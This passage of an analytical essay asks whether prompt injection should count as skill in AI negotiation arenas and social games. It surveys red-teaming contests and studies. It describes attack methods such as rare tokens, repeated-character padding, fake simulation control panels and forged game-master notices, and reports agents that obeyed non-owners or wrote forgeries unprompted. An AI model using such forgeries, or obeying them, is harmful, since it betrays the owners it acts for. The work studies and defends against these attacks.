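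Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested deployed agents more directly. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, file storage and access to a chat server. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. In the case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, could be fooled by people impersonating their owners, and spread unsafe practices to each other. They also resisted some attempts, including an injection that a researcher broadcast to them.

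This is enough to justify testing for resistance, but it doesn't establish how often agents meet or obey hostile messages, because the researchers were looking for failures and one failure was enough for a case study. The attackers were also mostly people, and the agents weren't competing for a score. Neither Moltbook nor *Agents of Chaos* shows whether purchasing agents commonly attack each other.

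### Exploiting how the opponent is built

The main argument against counting injection is that it exploits how the opponent was built and has little to do with the game. The purest examples come from Tensor Trust, an online game about breaking into imaginary bank accounts (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player protected an account with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, all written for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker, who could see none of these, submitted a text that the game placed between the two instructions. If the model replied "access granted", the attacker took some of the money.

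Some players discovered that a rare token, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat, often made the model ignore the defender's instructions. Others filled their attacks with long blocks of a repeated character, which made the model treat the opening instruction as unrelated text. These tricks took ingenuity to find, but they exploited weaknesses in one model and would have worked just as well in a negotiation or a quiz as in a bank game.

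A defender of injection can reply that every opponent's judgement depends on how it is built, and that good players take advantage of this. Human negotiators open with an extreme price partly because it will pull the other person's judgement towards it, and few people would call that cheating. If exploiting an opponent's construction ruled out skill, much of ordinary persuasion wouldn't count as skill either.

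It may be better to ask whether the message depends on the game. A seller who opens at 80 has to guess what the object is worth to the buyer, and a lie about costs has to fit what the buyer already knows, but the rare token required no knowledge of the game. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar attack on newer models, a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With minimal changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Success with such a template is very weak evidence that an attacker understands any particular scenario.

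Inject+Voss is harder to classify. Its false claim of authority could have worked in many settings, but its author also had to know which information was worth stealing and how to use it. An experiment could measure skill at using information separately from the ability to obtain it by giving every agent its opponent's limit at the start and comparing the prices they get.

### How long an attack lasts

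An injection that wins may also stop working when someone updates the opponent. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a scenario very close to an arena, in which the defender played a merchant in a game and the attacker claimed the game master's authority to get free goods. With Claude Opus 4.6 attacking, this worked in 10 of 45 battles, all of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then added a paragraph to the defender's prompt, telling it to trust the earlier, main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. After that change, the attack failed in all 45 battles.

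The added paragraph didn't help in another scenario, where the defender had to protect a previous user's password. Attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 battles with the paragraph and 18 of 45 without it. This makes sense, because an attacker can obtain a password without contradicting anything in the prompt.

New models can have a similar effect. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of Tensor Trust's full records, found that players also repaired their own defences. After a player changed a broken defence, the success rate of closely related attacks against that player fell by 24.5 percentage points more than it did against other players over the same period.

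Ordinary strategies also stop working when opponents learn about them, so this alone can't disqualify injection as strategic skill. A seller who always bluffs about costs will eventually meet buyers who don't believe the bluff. But those buyers have become better at bargaining, while the merchant with the extra paragraph has learned nothing about prices. Its designer removed the attacker's advantage just by telling it whom to trust.

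Some attacks keep working for longer and work on more models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks across models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time against the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, reports the same tendency and also that models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

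Jain and colleagues' results fit this pattern less neatly. The researchers replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three models. The attacks worked again on the original model 67.2% of the time, but on the other models only 11.8%. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate as a defender, yet attacks that had beaten it worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5 of 36 trials and on Gemini in 3 of 36. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

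A likely explanation is that Opus was unusually weak in the password scenario, which accounted for 9 of its 25 defeats. An attack that overcomes a model's general resistance may work widely, but one that exploits an isolated weakness may not, even if the model is strong overall. In an arena, a win against one opponent doesn't show which kind of attack succeeded.

### Scoring attack and defence

Contests designed around injection had to decide what counts as doing well, and arenas can learn from their answers. Tensor Trust scored players by a single bank balance, which grew when they broke into accounts and, by small amounts, when they fended off attacks. Toyer and colleagues noticed that leading players were reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences, so they divided accounts into ranks and restricted attacks on players of lower rank, for example by banning vowels. The combined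 score had rewarded players for their choice of victim, much as an arena rating depends on the pool of opponents.

For their benchmarks, Toyer and colleagues measured defence by both the share of attacks a model resisted and the share of correct access codes it accepted. They needed both measures because some small Llama models resisted attacks by refusing nearly everything, including the correct code.

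The 2024 SaTML contest scored attack and defence separately. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first built defences to protect a six-character secret in a model's prompt, then tried to extract each other's secrets. The best defence was the one that the fewest teams broke. The organisers also tested whether each protected model could still do unrelated tasks, and accepted only 44 of the 72 defences.

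For each defence that a team broke, its attack score was

$$\text{score} = \left(\max(0,\ 1050 - 50c) + b\right) \times 0.85^{\,n},$$

where $c$ is the number of scored chats the team opened with that defence, $b$ is a bonus of up to 200 for being early, and $n$ is the number of teams that broke it in the end. If a team got there first in three chats and only one other team followed, it earned about 795 points. If ten teams broke the same defence, the first earned only about 217. The formula therefore rewarded breaking strong defences, and doing it efficiently. Attackers eventually broke every defence at least once.

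The later competitions on Gray Swan's platform assigned the roles differently. People attacked, and the models of large developers defended. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these contests kept some record of both roles:

| Contest | Measure of attack | Measure of defence | How attacks carried over |
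|---|---|---|---|
| Toyer and colleagues | Money taken from other accounts | Attacks resisted and correct codes accepted | Many worked on other models; of three tried widely on real chatbots, one worked reliably |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Secrets extracted, with few chats and early | Number of teams that broke the defence | Two winning teams adapted a common attack to each defence |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Successful policy violations | Success rate against each model | Attacks on resistant models carried over best |
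| Dziemian and colleagues | Harmful actions caused and hidden | Success rate against each model | The same, with almost no transfer from weak models to the strongest |
| Jain and colleagues | Battles won as attacker | Battles lost as defender | 67.2% on the same model, 11.8% on others |

### Is injection a stable ability?

If injection is a skill, the same agents should be good at it in different scenarios and against different opponents. Among people, there is some evidence of this. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence at SaTML, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attack. Suppose the same 39 teams had taken part in both phases and the results were unrelated. The chance of at least two names appearing in both top threes would be

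$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{36}{1} + 1}{\binom{39}{3}} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The overlap is therefore probably not luck, though it could reflect effort as well as talent. Knowledge of defence also helped attackers directly. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers often assumed, usually correctly, that other teams had built defences like their own.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few participants produced a large share of the successful attacks. They identified five groups of widely applicable attacks, and in four of those groups one person had written every attack.

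The evidence for models is more mixed. Jain and colleagues had three models attack and defend in every combination, with 315 battles for each model in each role:

| Model | Won as attacker | Lost as defender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 9.5% |

Gemini was better than GPT-5.4 at attacking and worse at defending, so a single number for "security skill" would hide this difference. The attack results are also less informative than they look, because 24 of Gemini's 38 wins were against itself. It won only 6.7% of its battles against the other two models, not far above GPT-5.4's 4.8% against its two rivals.

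The ranking of attackers also changed with the scenario. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker overall but the strongest in the role of false game master, where it won 8 of 15 battles. Gemini won 4 and Opus none. Opus had lost all five of its battles against Gemini in that scenario, but in the later experiment with the added paragraph it won 10 of 15 against an unprotected Gemini. These results can't support a ranking of models as forgers, because there were so few battles and model services change. All three models have also since been replaced.

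One finding does look like evidence of strategy. The attacking model won 13 of 36 battles when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but none without that history, though it had 15 attempts either way. Successful attackers were therefore learning from failure, as a negotiator does when testing the other side's limits.

However, the defender in those battles couldn't remember previous attempts. In a separate comparison, giving the defender a memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. An opponent in a negotiation normally remembers what the other side has said, so results against defenders without memory may exaggerate what an attacker could do within one match.

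None of these contests had the same agents bargain without injection, so the results can't show whether skill at attacking is distinct from skill at negotiating. But resistance to attack doesn't simply follow from general ability. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the correlation between models' scores on a hard science test and their vulnerability to attack was −0.31, which chance could easily explain.

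A direct test would give the same agents three tasks: bargaining through a clean channel, attacking a fixed set of targets, and resisting a fixed set of attackers. If the agents ranked nearly the same on all three, counting injection would do little harm to a negotiation score. If the rankings differed, a combined score would mix abilities that a reader might want to know separately. Jain and colleagues' figures make different rankings seem more likely.

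### Would rewarding injection spread it?

Another objection is that arenas influence what people build. If forged notices win, entrants will write more of them, and developers who train models on arena results may produce models that attack without being told to. The search procedure of Wang and colleagues is already a small example, since it arrived at forged notices just by keeping whatever earned the most.

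In Tensor Trust, human players could read every attack on their own account. Chen and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded, its target used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% when it failed. Of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had first received as a target. These borrowed texts worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that no one else had used before.

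This also weakens the case for treating a high attack score as skill. A player could score well by collecting other people's attacks, which would be easier in an arena that publishes its transcripts.

But the best reply comes from the same records, in which receiving an attack rarely turned a player into an attacker. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. Players who were already attacking heavily did most of the copying. Exposure also led to repairs. Of the breaches whose victim returned within a week, 78% were followed by a changed defence. An arena that allows injection may therefore help opponents become more resistant.

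I expect that reply to hold better for people than for training. A person who joins an attacking game has already chosen to attack, but training that rewards every win will strengthen whatever produced it, even if the model never made that choice. Jain and colleagues also point out that an attacking model's own refusals limit the attacks it can produce. So before any training happens, an arena that counts injection may rank a model that declines to forge a notice below one that is willing, even if the two bargain equally well.

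### What human players allow

Similar questions have come up in human games. Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their contest on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which computer programs played many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that worked together in an anniversary tournament. When two of them met, they recognised each other by a set pattern of opening moves, and one then cooperated while the other betrayed it round after round and collected the highest payoff. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

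The rules allowed multiple entries, and the result stood. But it was a poor guide to how well a single program plays against strangers, which Axelrod had set out to learn. A follow-up in 2005 included a contest with one entry per person, so the organisers could recognise Southampton's achievement and still address the original question.

A buyer that obeys a forged notice acts like Southampton's sacrificial programs, giving up its own payoff to raise someone else's. But Southampton owned both programs, while the buyer's owner never agreed to the sacrifice. The precedent also suggests that technical fixes such as removing chat may not be enough, because Southampton's programs communicated through their moves.

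Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, depends on players lying to each other. In postal and online games, a gamemaster collects the secret orders and announces the results, and house rules commonly forbid players to impersonate the gamemaster. Some groups allow "black press", public statements that one player writes in another's name. Lies and even forged names can therefore be acceptable between players, who have reason to doubt each other, but impersonating the gamemaster usually isn't, because the game only works if everyone believes the gamemaster.

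Moderators of forum Mafia, the online relative of Werewolf, often draw this line with specific rules. They may reserve a text colour for their own announcements and forbid players to quote private messages from the moderator, whether the quotation is genuine or invented. Players may still claim any role in their own words. The ban covers genuine quotations because, if they were allowed, a convincing fake would become the best move in the game.

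Under such rules, Team 14's bot could probably still have claimed that there were two Seers, because it spoke as a player, but the forged announcements at the AGI-thon would have been illegal. Players ban forged announcements because deception between players stops being interesting when nobody can rely on the results, so the ban doesn't prove that forging one takes no skill. The same reason applies just as well to language models.

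### Four policies

An arena can allow injection and count the wins, ban it and disqualify offenders, block it technically, or score attack, resistance and ordinary play separately. A score means something different under each policy:

| Policy | Question about the agent | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and count | How much can it win from these opponents with any message it can send? | How it would do against opponents that ignore forgeries |
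| Ban and disqualify | How well does it play while keeping to a rule against injection? | How it copes with opponents that break the rule |
| Block technically | How well does it play when hostile messages don't arrive? | Whether it would send or obey them |
| Score separately | How well does it bargain, how well does it resist, and how well can it attack? | How much weight each ability deserves |

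The choice can easily change who comes first. Take two sellers in the 40/60 game. By ordinary bargaining, the first gains 10 on average and the second gains 12. The first also sends a forged notice that makes a share $q$ of buyers reveal their limit, after which it closes at 59 and gains 19. Its average is

$$10(1 - q) + 19q = 10 + 9q,$$

which is more than 12 when $q$ is above about 22%. If 40% of buyers are vulnerable, the forger averages 13.6 and wins the ranking. With an effective block, it comes second. With a ban, it is out of the contest if anyone catches it. Separate scores would show a better bargainer and a worse one that can fool 40% of these buyers.

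Allowing injection and counting the wins is reasonable for a contest about security, or one openly meant to find who can win by any means. It is a poor choice for an arena advertised as measuring negotiation or social reasoning. The organisers would also have to publish which opponents took part, since $q$ depends on them.

A ban requires a rule that agents can follow and organisers can check. As the rules of forum Mafia suggest, an arena could forbid any message that is laid out as an official notice or quotes one, whether it is true or false. The harness can distinguish the notices it sent from text written by players, so it could enforce much of this without judging anyone's intentions. Bare orders would be harder to ban, because "vote for Blue" is normal play. A ban would also let organisers measure whether a model still forges notices after reading the rule, which is probably more important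 to its developer than its rank as a negotiator.

Blocking injections needs less judgement during a match, but it can fail without anyone noticing. Practised attackers can get past most filters. When one does, the arena is in effect allowing injection and counting the wins again, but only the best attackers benefit, and everyone else believes the channel is free of injections. A numbers-only channel avoids this but can't test persuasion.

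Separate scoring gives the most information but needs the most matches, because each agent has to play through a clean channel, face hostile opponents supplied by the organisers, and perhaps attack a fixed set of targets. The resistance test also has to include harmless requests, or an agent that refuses to talk would get the best score. Resistance doesn't have to make an agent unhelpful. Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition in which all entrants built on the same small model. One team's defender lost only 8.5% of its battles, against 29.6% for the organisers' basic version, and completed all of its ordinary tasks within three attempts. Across teams, vulnerability and success at ordinary tasks were almost uncorrelated.

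For most negotiation arenas and social games, the best form of separate scoring would rank agents on ordinary play and resistance to injection, and record attacks without rewarding them. Resistance benefits clients whoever the opponent is, while a prize for attacks would encourage entrants to collect and refine working forgeries. Organisers could still study and share the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues shared attacks with the developers of the affected models and with government institutes, but published only 95, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models.

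A company choosing a purchasing agent would then look first at the scores for play and resistance. The attack record would matter more to the model's developer, especially any forged notices the model wrote without anyone suggesting it.
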